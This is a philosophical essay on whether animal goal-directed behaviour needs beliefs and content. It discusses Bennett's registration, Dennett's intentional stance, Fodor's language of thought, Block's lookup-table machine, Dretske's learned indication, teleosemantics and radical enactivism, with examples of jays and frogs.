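Okasha thinks that these difficulties leave two options. The first is that goal-directed processes share an internal state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. The second is that we group together processes as different as homing and the growth of a tadpole only because they all remind us of someone pursuing an aim. The second option has some force, because we learn nothing about how a tadpole becomes a frog by learning how a salmon finds its stream. It is compatible with the mind-neutral stance, though, because predicting a jay takes a generalisation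 that is true of jays, whether or not jays and tadpoles form a single natural kind. The dried-up stream is a harder problem for the stance. The outcome cannot explain what the fish does in that case, so something about the fish must.

### What would work and what the animal registers

Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, a short reply to Dennett, summarises the account of goals and information from his book *Linguistic Behaviour* (1976). He starts from an idea he found in the philosopher Charles Taylor. At a given moment, an animal may be built and placed so that if it soon does an action A, it will shortly afterwards come to be in a condition G, such as eating. Bennett calls such an animal A/G. A jay standing over a buried peanut is dig/eat. If the peanut were on a high branch, the jay would be fly/eat.

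Whether an animal is A/G is a fact about its body and surroundings, and we can establish it without knowing anything about the animal's mind. The obvious way to define a goal is then by a law that connects such facts with behaviour:

*For any action A that the animal can perform, if it is A/G, it does A.*

An animal whose goal is eating would kill when killing would get it a meal and climb when climbing would. Eating is the goal because the actions vary while the result stays the same, which is the plasticity Nagel was looking for.

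No real animal obeys this law. Bennett says that for any animal and any G, he could rig up a situation that refutes it. He could decide, for example, to feed the animal if and only if it lies down and stands up three times in quick succession. Lying down and standing up would then be a perfectly good way to get food, and the animal is physically able to do it, but it will not do it unless Bennett somehow informs it of the arrangement. The law therefore needs to mention the animal's information:

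*For any action A that the animal can perform, if it registers that it is A/G, it does A.*

Bennett introduced "registers" as a deliberately minimal term for having information, so that he could describe animals to which we might hesitate to attribute beliefs.

The two laws give different predictions about the jay in two situations. If someone has secretly put a peanut at site one, where the jay has never hidden anything, the law without registration predicts that the jay will dig there, because digging would bring it food. The law with registration doesn't predict this, because the jay has no information about the peanut. If someone has removed the peanut from site three, the law without registration gives no grounds for expecting the jay to dig there, because digging would not bring it food. The jay digs there anyway, because it still registers digging at site three as a way of getting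 food. In this case, and in that of the salmon heading for a dry stream, the animal's information allows us to explain its behaviour by a goal it can no longer reach.

People can easily miss the need for registration because they so often share the animal's information. Bennett suggests that a two-year-old predicts what other people will do from what they want and what the child itself believes about the world, while a five-year-old also allows for what the other person believes. This is his interpretation of findings by the psychologist Henry Wellman, who thought that very young children understand others through wants alone. If Bennett is right, the two-year-old in effect uses the law without registration, which works well until the child knows something the other person doesn't.

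Registering that there is a peanut at site three does not by itself lead a bird that wants food to dig. The bird also has to register digging there as a way of getting the peanut. This is why Bennett begins with information about means and ends. Information about where things are affects behaviour indirectly, by changing what the animal registers as a means.

The law must also account for appetite. A jay that has just eaten its fill may have all the same information and stay on its perch. Bennett therefore says that an animal has G as its goal when it is in a condition C in which it always does whatever it thinks will achieve G. Hunger would be one such condition. He warns that even this is far too simple. If digging and begging would both bring food, for example, the formula seems to require the jay to do both. A full account would have to include the drawbacks of each action and the animal's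 competing goals.

The formula nevertheless excludes some cases. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, applies it to a vending machine described by the philosopher Ned Block. In its starting state, the machine gives a Coke for a dime. A nickel switches it to a second state, in which it gives a Coke for one more nickel. Block called this second state a low-level analogue of a desire for a nickel. Bennett objects that in this state the machine does nothing to get a nickel and only responds if one arrives. A thermostat is a better illustration because it closes a switch and the room gets warmer. But Bennett denies that its behaviour deserves a goal explanation either, because a single mechanism accounts for everything it does.

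Bennett thinks that attempts to define a goal purely by describing behaviour, without saying that the animal behaves as it does because of the goal, have all failed badly enough to suggest that it can't be done. Okasha reached a similar verdict about the mid-century accounts in a different way, and the difference matters for neutrality. Okasha looks for a common inner state that represents the goal, whereas Bennett asks only for a generalisation linking what the animal registers to what it does, and leaves open how the animal's body makes that generalisation true.

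### Why goal and registration come before desire and belief

The formula with condition C uses "thinks" where the earlier law used "registers". Bennett holds that belief is one kind of registration, just as desire and intention are kinds of goal, so an animal may register something without believing it. This is his answer to a critic who might suspect that registration is just belief under another name.

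Bennett holds that the concepts of belief and desire apply strongly to humans and apes and less strongly to monkeys. Other animals have no beliefs or desires, but we can still describe them with weaker analogues of these concepts. If we started with belief, we would have to either attribute it to these simpler animals or say nothing about their goals. Bennett starts with the genus so that we can explain their behaviour first and then ask how much of it warrants the terms "belief" and "desire". He adds that belief differs from other registration in degree, and that he probably did not describe the difference correctly. He doesn't think this matters much, because the structure of the genus provides most of the explanation.

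Ackerman (1978), in *Jonathan Bennett Linguistic Behaviour*, a critical notice of the book, reports that Bennett's later account of belief includes "educability", by which he partly meant an animal's capacity to learn. She notes that he included it to help ground the notion of belief in behaviour. He therefore can't cite it as independent evidence that belief is grounded this way.

Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, explains why educability might matter more than a large stock of responses. The zoologist Donald Griffin had imagined two planes, one flown by a kamikaze pilot and the other guided by a heat-seeking device, and suggested that a simple dialogue could convince us that one of them had a conscious pilot. Bennett agreed, but he then imagined an enormously complicated hard-wired device that could supply the pilot's side of the conversation but could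 not learn anything. He held that this device would pass the test without being conscious. In his view, appropriate replies are evidence of consciousness only because, among the creatures we know, those with many responses are also flexible.

This example concerns consciousness, which is a separate question from belief, but the same contrast applies to information. One jay might go back to site three every day even though a thief always gets there first, while another might give up after a few empty holes. On the first morning, both would register that digging there will bring food. Only the second bird's registration responds to evidence against it, so "belief" fits it better. Any exact line between the two birds would be arbitrary, which is consistent with Bennett's view that the difference is a matter of degree.

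Registration has since proved useful in psychology. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, acknowledge Bennett's book as their inspiration but ask a different question, which is what a creature could represent that would let it track other creatures' beliefs without having the concept of belief. They compare this with avoiding poisonous food by its smell, which tracks toxicity well enough to keep someone safe even if she doesn't know what a toxin is.

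Butterfill and Apperly propose that an individual registers an object at a location if it most recently encountered the object there. The registration is correct if the object is still there. Suppose one jay watches another hide a peanut at site three, and the owner moves the peanut after the watcher leaves. The watcher still registers the peanut at site three, which is now incorrect, and will look for it there. The owner could predict this by keeping track of where the watcher last encountered the peanut. Butterfill and Apperly note that scrub-jays do move their food in ways that keep competitors from knowing where it is. They suggest that such a minimal theory of mind may enable the birds to do this, but they don't claim that the evidence settles the matter.

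Registration in this sense is a relation between a bird, a peanut and a place, so it avoids the problem of wording that makes belief awkward. If site three is also the site nearest the door, a jay that registers the peanut at site three also registers it at the site nearest the door. On Bennett's stronger account, the animal registers *that* digging will bring food, which raises the question of how to word the "that" clause. Still, the simpler relation shows that a state can guide action and be mistaken without having everything we expect of a belief.

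### Memory and learning in bits

Bennett's law requires the jay to have its information when it acts, possibly long after acquiring it. Learning is acquiring the information, and memory stores it until the jay acts. In Bennett's trick with the food, an animal can get a meal by lying down and standing up three times, but it does so only after training. Its goal and the feeding arrangement have not changed, so we explain the new behaviour by a change in the animal's information.

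A trained response may instead be a habit, which the animal performs regardless of the goal. Okasha describes two tests proposed by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. In one, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive to it. A rat that presses anyway is acting from habit. In the other, a different action starts to bring the food, and the rat has to learn this. Okasha thinks the second test is too strict a condition for acting from belief-like and desire-like states, because it requires a grasp of cause and effect that simpler cases of acting on information may not need. Someone who takes the mind-neutral stance can use both tests without settling that dispute. If the rat changes its response when the lever stops working, that is good evidence that it had information about the lever, whether or not it grasps causes.

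Information theory gives a measure of how much information a memory holds. Suppose a jay has hidden a peanut at one of four equally likely sites. Someone who knows only this could find the right site by asking two yes-or-no questions, first whether it is in the left-hand pair and then whether it is the nearer of the remaining two. The uncertainty is therefore log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

Now suppose that the jay's memory picks out the right site 85% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other three. Once we know which site the memory picks out, that site has a probability of 0.85 and each of the others has 0.05. The formula that gave the cost of sending a noisy bar code now gives the uncertainty that remains:

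−0.85 log₂ 0.85 − 3 × (0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.20 + 0.65 = 0.85 bits

The memory has reduced the uncertainty from 2 bits to about 0.85 (the resemblance to the 85% is a coincidence), supplying about 1.15 bits. If the memory were right only a quarter of the time, with its errors spread in the same way, it would supply nothing, because that is no better than guessing. At 55% it would supply about 0.29 bits. A young bird that improved from 55% to 85% would therefore have gained about 0.86 bits of information about where its food is. We could say this without deciding whether the bird has any beliefs.

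The amount of information in the memory depends on the pattern of errors as well as their number. If the memory is still right 85% of the time but always errs towards the next site clockwise, only two sites remain possible. The remaining uncertainty falls to about 0.61 bits, and the memory contains about 1.39 bits of information. The bird may do no better at finding food, because it still starts at the right site on 85% of its visits and benefits from the extra information only if it tries the correct neighbouring site next.

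These amounts are averages over many visits. When the memory is right, it raises the probability of the true site from 25% to 85%, a gain of log₂(0.85/0.25), or about 1.766 bits. When it is wrong, it lowers that probability from 25% to 5%, a loss of about 2.322 bits, so someone who relies on it is then worse off than someone with no memory. Weighted by how often each happens, the gain and loss again come to a net gain of 1.15 bits.

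The calculation doesn't depend on how the jay stores the information. The bird might have something like a map of the tray, or just a stronger tendency to approach one site than the others. Both could supply 1.15 bits, though a map would be easier to put to a new use. The chickadees avoided full holes while hiding seeds and sought them out when hungry. This use of stored information was more flexible than a tendency to approach would allow, and measuring the information in bits would not have shown that flexibility.

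The figure of 1.15 bits also doesn't measure what remembering is like for the jay, if it is like anything. A person who vividly recalls burying a key under the third flowerpot and a person who just finds herself walking to it could have equally accurate memories. The figure doesn't depend on understanding either. A jay might know that peanuts are food, that thieves take them and that a peanut can't be in two places at once, or it might know none of this. The figure is the same in both cases if the jay picks out the right site equally often, with the same pattern of errors.

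The measure doesn't even depend on whether a memory is true. Suppose a damaged memory always picks out the site one place clockwise from the correct one. Anyone who knows about the damage can work out where the food is, so the memory supplies the full 2 bits, even though a jay that trusts it will dig in the wrong place every time.

### Dennett's small step

The damaged memory shows why counting bits of information cannot establish that a system has beliefs. Dennett still called the step from information to belief small in *Intentional Systems*, for a reason that depends on what he meant by information.

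Dennett included "misinformation, if any" in the information he attributed to the chess computer. He called it "a small step" to describe this information as the computer's beliefs, and its goals and subgoals as its desires. He explained that possessing information or misinformation is as intentional a notion as believing, and that goals need the same kind of specification as desires.

Dennett used "intentional" to mean, roughly, referentially opaque, and "has the information that" is as opaque as "believes that". A chess computer can have the information that the queen is attacking its king without having the information that the piece carved by its opponent's daughter is attacking its king, even if the queen is that piece.

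Dennett also distinguished using information from merely storing it. He imagined a sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. In a sense the sheik possesses all the information in it, but this sense is too weak to describe the chess computer, which uses its information to select a move. Dennett called the stronger kind "epistemic possession" and described it as an analogue of belief. The sheik's bookshelves hold far more bits than a jay's memory, which is another reason not to measure possession in bits.

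With information understood in this way, it is a short step to belief, and beim Graben takes it without comment when his summary of the passage glosses Dennett's "possession of certain information" as beliefs. The word "misinformation" is also essential, because a system may act on information that is false. A chess computer might read the position from sensors under the board, one of which is faulty, so that the computer registers a bishop one square from where it really stands. An opponent who knows about the fault can predict that the computer will play the best move for the wrong position. If "information" covered only truths, the opponent would have to leave out the bishop's supposed square and would predict some other move. The law that left out registration failed in the same way, since it went wrong about the jay as soon as somebody took the peanut.

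Ordinary English suggests restricting information to truths, since nobody can be informed that the bishop is on a square where it isn't, only misinformed. Even Bennett, in his 1983 summary, writes of an animal's being A/G as a *fact* that may register on it. He can't mean that all registrations are true, since belief is one kind of registration and beliefs can be false. If information were restricted to truths, it would be very different from belief, but it couldn't explain mistakes. Once we include misinformation, we are attributing states that can be right or wrong about something, which is a large part of what it takes to have a belief.

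The mind-neutral stance can explain the jay's mistakes as mistakes only by allowing that the jay's information can be false, so it is not neutral about everything. A defender can correctly reply that a state carrying such information may still fall short of belief, because it may be insensitive to evidence or tied to a single use. Bennett's distinction between genus and species therefore still holds.

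On the 15% of visits when the memory in our example picks out the wrong site, the jay digs where it never buried anything, so we can't avoid false information by treating the memory as accurate but outdated, as we might for the robbed jay. We can call the memory wrong, and accept that it was about where the peanut went, or we can say only that it usually correlates with the right site and this time did not. The second description is safer, but it doesn't explain why the correlation with the right site should be the one that matters, since a memory that always picked out the neighbouring site would correlate with the peanut's location just as well.

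## The view that beliefs and goals are inner causes

Realists about inner causes hold that a belief is a state inside the animal that helps produce its behaviour and has its own content, whether or not mentioning the belief would help anyone predict the animal. This gives them a reason to say, as most people would, that a jay's memory is false when it leads the bird to a site where it never buried anything. A correlation between the memory and burial sites would not be enough to justify calling the memory false. Realists therefore have to explain where a state's content comes from and how it can matter to what the state causes.

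### Fodor's sentences in the head

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that beliefs are inner causes because everyday explanations that appeal to them succeed. In one of his examples, a stranger telephones Fodor from Arizona to invite him to lecture, and Fodor accepts and says which flight he will take. Days later, the stranger drives to the airport and Fodor walks off the plane. Dennett's story of Mrs Gardner's telephone call is similar, but Dennett concludes only that there is a real pattern in what people do. Fodor also wanted to explain why the pattern holds, and his answer was that something in his head represented the flight and caused him to catch it.

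Nerve cells respond to electrical and chemical signals, not to meanings, so it may seem miraculous that a thought about catching a flight causes the right movements for catching it. Fodor thought computers showed how this could happen. Suppose Ava believes that her keys are in the car or in her coat, discovers that they aren't in the car, and concludes that they are in her coat. A machine can do the same if it stores "A or B" and "not A" and follows a rule to add "B" whenever it holds strings of those shapes. The rule depends only on the shapes of the strings, yet it never leads from truths to a falsehood. Fodor held that thinking is a process of this kind, carried out on a system of symbols in the brain that combine as words do, which he called the language of thought.

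On this view, to believe something is to have a symbol with that meaning stored so that it can guide inference and action, and to want something is to have such a symbol with a different role. Fodor pointed out that anyone who can think that the jay chased the squirrel can also think that the squirrel chased the jay, which we would expect if thoughts consist of reusable parts.

The theory explains how physical causes could operate in line with what symbols mean, but not why a particular symbol means what it does. *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, which defends a different realist theory, distinguishes a state's causal role inside the head from its relation to something outside. The jay's stored state sends it to site three whether or not the peanut is there. In a law connecting that state with digging, the content could therefore be merely a label for the state.

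Bennett would also resist inferring from a true attribution of belief that the belief is an item inside the animal. "The jay thinks that digging will bring it food" might be true even if no single thing in the jay is the belief, just as a person can be in a hurry without having a hurry inside her. This fits his view that a belief can explain a movement without being named as its cause.

### A machine that looks up every answer

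One can argue that a system's inner workings matter without assuming that they contain sentences. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* does this by describing a machine that behaves intelligently but isn't intelligent. The example draws on Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Someone who thinks that behaviour alone determines whether something is intelligent might define intelligence, in the sense of being able to think at all, as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything the judge types.

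Block asks us to imagine programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is finite, because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so fast. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, a machine with this list finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next message, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on for the rest of the hour.

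Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and put it on the list. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we stop giving him the credit once we know how he chooses his moves.

Block accepts that a thinker need not work as we do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and turn out to process information quite differently, and he says it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He argues only that some ways of producing the right behaviour rule out intelligence. Elsewhere he points out that we often assume an inner cause even when we describe what someone did. The same motions might be throwing if they have one mental cause and a dance to get ants off if they have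 another.

The obvious objection is that the list would be too long. Block uses an admittedly arbitrary figure of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He also describes a smaller machine that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say, but the judge's fifty sentences would still allow 10⁷⁵⁰ different conversations.

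Dennett replies that no such machine could exist. Anything of a practical size that replies sensibly to whatever we say must be working out its replies, so its conversation is excellent evidence about what is inside it. He had little patience with appeals to bare possibility. *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay about lookup tables on the site Read the Sequences, quotes a passage in which he calls a descendant of Block's machine a "logically possible" but fantastic being. The quotation marks are his and signal doubt.

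Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. A definition of intelligence has to fit every conceivable case, so one conceivable machine that replies sensibly without thinking refutes this definition. One could add to it that an intelligent system must find its replies without a search that grows explosively. But that is a condition on how the system works inside, so anyone who adds it concedes Block's point.

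Block is right, and his point applies to belief as well as intelligence. Dennett claims that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. This is a claim about what belief is, so it has to hold even for machines that nobody could build. He could accept that the lookup machine is a believer. He could instead require believers to produce their behaviour in a less wasteful way, but then predictability would no longer be all there is to belief. His reply does protect the stance as a practical method, because nobody who meets a good conversationalist needs to worry that it is a lookup table with 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

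The argument doesn't establish as much as Fodor wanted, because it rules out only one kind of internal structure. Bennett draws a similarly modest lesson from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following a rulebook. Bennett accepts that our concepts of belief and desire probably put some constraints on what happens between input and output, but says that we learn almost nothing from the example about what those constraints are. He mentions the possibility that the inner routes serving a single goal should tend to overlap physically. In Block's machine, the routes to different replies share a search procedure but otherwise run through separate entries on a list.

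### How learning can give a state its content

The American philosopher Fred Dretske tried to show how an inner state could acquire a meaning that helps to explain behaviour. Suppose a young jay lives where every orange and black butterfly is poisonous. Whenever it sees one, part of its brain enters a state, W. Since W occurs only when a poisonous butterfly is nearby, it indicates one, as smoke indicates fire.

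At this stage W can't be false. Dretske illustrates this with a doorbell that normally rings only when someone presses the button. If a short circuit sets it off, the ring doesn't indicate, even falsely, that someone is at the door.

The jay then eats one of the butterflies and is sick. From then on, W makes the jay turn away. Learning has connected W to this movement because W indicated something poisonous. If W had indicated something nutritious, the jay would have learned to peck instead. Dretske claims that W has thereby acquired the *function* of indicating poisonous butterflies. A fuel gauge also has an indicating function, but an engineer gave it that function, and nobody gave W its own. Anything with a function can fail to perform it, so if the wind brings in a harmless butterfly with the same colours and W occurs, W misrepresents the butterfly as poisonous.

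To show that W's meaning matters, Dretske separates what triggers a movement from what set up the connection behind it. A drop in temperature triggers a thermostat, but the electrician's wiring explains why the thermostat turns on the heating and not the garage light. Similarly, electrical activity in the jay's brain triggers its turn, but what W indicated during learning explains why W leads to turning away and not to pecking, so W's meaning can help explain the behaviour without triggering the movement.

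A critic may object that the same nerve cells would turn the bird's head today even if they had a different history, so the meaning has no effect now. *It Is What You Think* (Lalor 1997) rejects the assumption behind such worries, that a mental state's small-scale physical structure fixes all of its causal powers. Dretske can also reply that he was explaining why the bird has this connection, which a description of today's nerve cells doesn't explain.

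Dretske requires more of learning than a gain in information. The jay's W carried as many bits of information about poison before the meal as after it, because in that region W always occurred with a poisonous butterfly. The jay did gain information about what happens when it eats one. But if a surgeon had wired another jay to avoid the same butterflies, its W would carry the same number of bits and make it turn away in the same way. On Dretske's view, the second jay's W has only the function that the surgeon gave it, so the bird does not yet have a belief.

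A representation can also keep its content after it stops carrying information. If the first jay moves to a valley where all the orange and black butterflies are harmless, W no longer carries the information that a poisonous one is nearby. It still represents each butterfly as poisonous, so it is now false every time. A damaged memory that always picks out the site next to the correct one is wrong for the same reason. It correlates perfectly with the peanut's location, but the jay uses it to decide where to dig, and it came to have that use because memories of this kind had led to food.

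Fodor objected that the theory needs a moment at which learning ends and the content becomes fixed, but any choice of that moment seems arbitrary. If a few harmless butterflies had flown past while the jay was still learning, W would have indicated "a poisonous butterfly or a harmless one that looks like it", so W would not be mistaken when the jay later saw a harmless one.

Dretske also held that there are no innate beliefs, because he thought we attribute beliefs to explain behaviour that an individual has learned. On his view, a belief cannot explain why a newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest, because the cuckoo has not had time to learn anything. Dennett replied that if trial and error in one lifetime can give a state a function, trial and error over many generations should be able to do so too. Bennett thinks that either learning or evolution can support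 explanations by belief and desire. He can imagine animals that have elaborate goals but could never learn anything, though he bets there are none.

### The frog and the lead pellet

Teleosemantics allows either kind of selection to give a state its content. It begins from what philosophers call the disjunction problem, a difficulty for the simpler idea that a belief is about whatever causes it. As *The Teleological Theory of Representation* points out, a plastic ice cream or a hologram can cause you to believe that there is an ice cream in front of you. If the belief were about all its causes, it would mean "there is a real ice cream, or a plastic one, or a hologram" and could never be false.

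On the teleological answer, a state's content depends only on what the state is *for*. An item has the purpose of doing something if it is there now because a past process selected items that did it. A desire's content is the result it has the purpose of producing. Beliefs don't have results of their own, since their normal purpose is to guide action so that desires are satisfied. A belief's content is therefore the condition under which the actions it prompts would satisfy those desires. The jay's digging would satisfy its desire for food only if the food were at site three, so the bird's state means that the food is at site three.

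Some beliefs seem to be useful because they are false. Natural selection may have inclined people to believe that they won't be hurt in an unavoidable fight, so that they don't flinch. On the theory in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, this belief isn't true just because it helps someone fight, since only a belief's normal purpose, which is to help the believer get what he wants, fixes its content. The paper's example is Cuthbert Coward, who cares more about staying unhurt than about winning. If the belief gets him into the fight and he is wounded, it has served a special purpose but failed in its normal one.

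The American philosopher Ruth Millikan, who published an influential version of teleosemantics in 1984, explains what a signal means by looking at the part of the system that uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms. A signal can therefore have a definite meaning while carrying very little information.

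A frog is a harder case. Signals from its eyes make it snap at small dark things that move, which are usually flies, but it will also swallow a lead pellet if someone tosses one past. Whether the frog has made a mistake depends on what the signal means:

| If the signal means | Lead pellet | Poisonous fly | Edible beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "small dark moving thing" | true | true | true |
| "fly" | false | true | false |
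| "food" | false | false | true |

The frog's ancestors rarely met lead pellets. Most of the small dark things that moved past them were flies, and most of the flies were food. Snapping helped those frogs survive, and the history is the same whether we say they snapped at flies, food or small dark moving things. Fodor concluded that we could not use selection to choose between these descriptions. Millikan chooses food, because snapping helped the frogs only when it got food into their stomachs. Someone who looks at what the eye can detect will prefer "small dark moving thing".

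Dennett warns against always choosing the most cautious reading. Many animals, including fish, have nerve cells that respond to shapes with left-right symmetry. The cautious reading is that these cells detect symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg noticed that before people put up buildings, almost the only things with this symmetry were other animals facing the viewer. Reading the cells' response as "something is looking at you" is less cautious, but it explains why a fish has such cells and why it gets ready to flee when they respond.

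Fodor wanted a theory of error that didn't appeal to purposes. Suppose he sees a cow, mistakes it for a horse and says "horse". He argued that cows can make him say "horse" only because horses do, whereas horses would make him say it even if cows never did. Fodor took this asymmetric dependence to show that the word means horse. Dennett objected that the dependence doesn't show why the word means "horse" rather than "horse or other four-legged animal that looks like one", unless Fodor relies on introspection or returns to purposes.

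The indeterminacy matters more to a realist than to Dennett, who expected some of it anyway. Teleosemantics was supposed to make error a fact about the animal and its history, but if that history allows all three readings, it leaves open whether a frog that swallows lead has made any mistake. (Enactivists object more radically that a function never adds up to content.)

A defender can accept this for frogs and still hold that other animals have more definite beliefs. Bennett looks for evidence in the animal's other behaviour, as with the fly-catcher that ignores other chances to eat bark. Where there is no such evidence, he leaves the question open, because a few undecided cases don't threaten the idea of error. That response seems right, but it makes the content depend on the animal's other behaviour and not just on its history of selection.

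### Original and derived intentionality

A shopping list is about milk only because somebody uses it to remember milk. Searle calls this derived intentionality and contrasts it with the original, or intrinsic, intentionality of the shopper's thoughts, which don't need anyone to give them meaning. He holds that computers have only the derived kind. Some scientists also treat intentionality as intrinsic. Kok (2026), for example, in *Representationalism can connect neuroscience and philosophy*, defines it as an inherent property of the content of memory representations.

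Dennett attacked the distinction with the example of a drinks machine. The machine is built in the United States and has a device that accepts quarters. If somebody puts in a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight, the device goes into the same state as it does for a quarter, and we call this an error. But the only reason to call the device a quarter detector, and not a quarter-or-disc detector, is that its owners want quarters. Panama's quarter-balboas were for some years so similar to quarters that a standard machine couldn't distinguish them. If the owners ship the machine to Panama and its new owners install it to collect quarter-balboas, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, though nothing inside the machine has changed.

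Searle and Fodor could agree with all this, since they regard the machine's intentionality as derived. Dennett then imagines a robot built by someone who wants to sleep until the year 2401 and needs his capsule protected. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, bargain with rival robots and make its own plans, some of which its designer would have hated. Dennett argues that if the robot's intentionality is only derived, so is ours, because natural selection designed us as machines for preserving genes. We would then have no special authority about what our thoughts mean, and where the evidence supports two interpretations equally well, no further fact would decide between them.

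The analogy is weaker at this step because derived intentionality, in Searle's sense, comes from somebody's thoughts or purposes. Dennett himself insists that genes have no thoughts and that natural selection represents nothing, so there is no earlier meaning for ours to come from. A supporter of teleosemantics could reasonably call our intentionality original, because no user or designer assigned the functions it depends on. But she could not guarantee that a thought always has one exact meaning, and the frog example gives her reason to doubt it.

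Bennett accepts that what an animal believes depends partly on its relations to its surroundings, but denies that its intentionality is therefore derived from something else's. He also thinks the drinks machine is a bad example, because its owners can change what counts as a mistake whenever they find a new use for it, whereas an animal's evolutionary origins stay the same throughout its life.

Bennett thinks the most serious flaw is probably that the machine's behaviour is too simple. It falls far short of his unity condition, so we can admit that the machine makes no errors of its own without admitting the same about animals with more complicated behaviour. He also objects that the machine pursues no goal. Like Block's Coke machine, it does nothing to get coins. If its goal were to get rid of its drinks, every coin that worked would help, and none would be a mistake. Dennett could say that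 it aims to please its owners, but Bennett thinks that would be frivolous.

Dennett (1993) replies in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* that he chose an example even worse than a thermostat so that nobody would claim there was a deep fact about its errors. He challenges anyone who believes in such facts to say what more complicated creatures have that provides them. He doubts that anything tracks meaning perfectly, and compares perfect tracking to a frictionless bearing, which real bearings only approximate.

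Bennett has a good answer about error, because the rest of a jay's behaviour can show that it has made a mistake at an empty site, whatever its evolutionary history. But Dennett's challenge was meant for people who think there must also be an exact fact about what the jay believed, and Bennett doesn't claim that there is one.

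## The view that goal-directed behaviour needs no content

Realists and Dennett disagree about what makes it true that a jay believes there is a peanut at site three, but both explain its digging by a belief that can be true or false. The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that most animal behaviour, and much human behaviour, involves no such state. They defend a radical form of enactivism, an approach that explains cognition by how an organism actively engages with its surroundings rather than by a model of them in its head. *Evolving Enactivism*, a series of posts about their 2017 book of the same name, argues that an animal can aim its behaviour at something without representing that thing as being any particular way.

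Hutto and Myin's claim depends on a demanding definition of content. To be in a state with content is to take things to be a certain way "such that they might not be so" (*Evolving Enactivism*, quoted in Evan Thompson's 2018 review). They call cognition basic if it doesn't involve public language or other cultural symbols, and they hold that all basic cognition lacks content.

### From covariation to contentless minds

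The argument has four steps:

1. Natural information is only covariation. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age because the number of rings varies with the age.
2. Covariation has no truth conditions. If a tree grows no ring in a bad year, its rings become a poorer guide to its age, but nothing in the trunk is false.
3. Natural selection and learning can tune an animal's response to a target without adding truth conditions. Frogs that snapped at flies ate well and left descendants that do the same.
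4. A mind without language has no other source of content. Basic minds are therefore directed at things in the world, but contentless.

Many realists accept the first two steps, and Dretske made much the same point with his doorbell example. In a review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, an earlier book by Hutto and Myin, Roberts describes their dilemma for anyone who hopes to find content already in natural information. Either information is only covariation, which isn't content, or it is something more, in which case it must be an irreducible property of some physical systems that nobody has explained.

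The third step is the controversial one, because teleosemantics says that selection or learning gives a state its content. Hutto and Myin deny this for two reasons. First, they argue that what the frog is sensitive to, and how it came to be so, fully explain its snapping, so attributing content would add nothing. Second, they say that a biological function sets a standard of success, not of truth. A heart that stops pumping has failed, but it hasn't made a mistake. The philosopher Marc Slors, in *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory*, likewise distinguishes feeding oneself successfully from getting something right.

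This lets Hutto and Myin avoid the dispute over whether the frog's signal means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". They say it means none of these. On their view, a frog that swallows a lead pellet has failed to feed itself, and there is no further question about what it took the pellet to be.

The philosopher John Haugeland described a case that supports this view, in which insect-eating birds have evolved to avoid yellow butterflies, most of which are poisonous. Because of a limitation in their colour vision, the birds also avoid an edible butterfly with an unusual pattern of red and green stripes. Every healthy bird of the species responds this way, and Haugeland could find nothing in their biology that would make yellow the target and their response to the stripes a mistake.

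Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, discuss Haugeland's birds but still defend teleosemantics. They accuse Hutto and Myin of conflating the demand that content be true or false with the demand that it present its object in one way and not another, as an opaque belief report does. They argue that teleosemantics meets the first demand and need not meet the second. In Millikan's version, a signal's truth condition is whatever state of affairs the signal has to match for the response to succeed in the normal way. When a passing shadow makes a frog snap, the signal is false, which explains why the frog catches nothing. A signal can also be true by accident, as when the frog's visual system misfires just as a fly is in range and the frog gets its meal by luck.

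Mann and Pain also worry that the dispute may be purely verbal, since Hutto and Myin agree with Millikan about how the frog works and how it evolved. This seems right for the frog. Hutto and Myin can also describe the lucky meal as a snap that reached its target although the usual cause of snapping was absent. If "true" means only "matched to the world in the way the response requires", they have no reason to refuse the word, but they will add that we mean much more than this when we call a person's belief true.

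### Directed at a fly, but not as a fly

Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, give up the assumption that intentionality always involves content, so they can hold that the frog's snap is directed at something even if it has no content. They call the contentless kind "ur-intentionality", from the German prefix for "original" or "primitive". An animal has it towards a thing if evolution or learning has shaped it to respond to that thing because such responses were beneficial. The frog is directed at the fly in this sense, and would be even if nobody had ever described a frog. But it isn't directed at the fly *as* food, because, as Slors explains, it has no contrasting concepts that would give "food" a meaning for it.

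Kiverstein and Rietveld (2015), in *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality*, agree that intentionality doesn't require content but find Hutto and Satne's account too thin. They point out that thermostats and guided missiles also respond to targets. Hutto and Satne could exclude these because engineers designed them, but Nagel's example of the knee reflex is harder to exclude, since it is presumably a product of natural selection.

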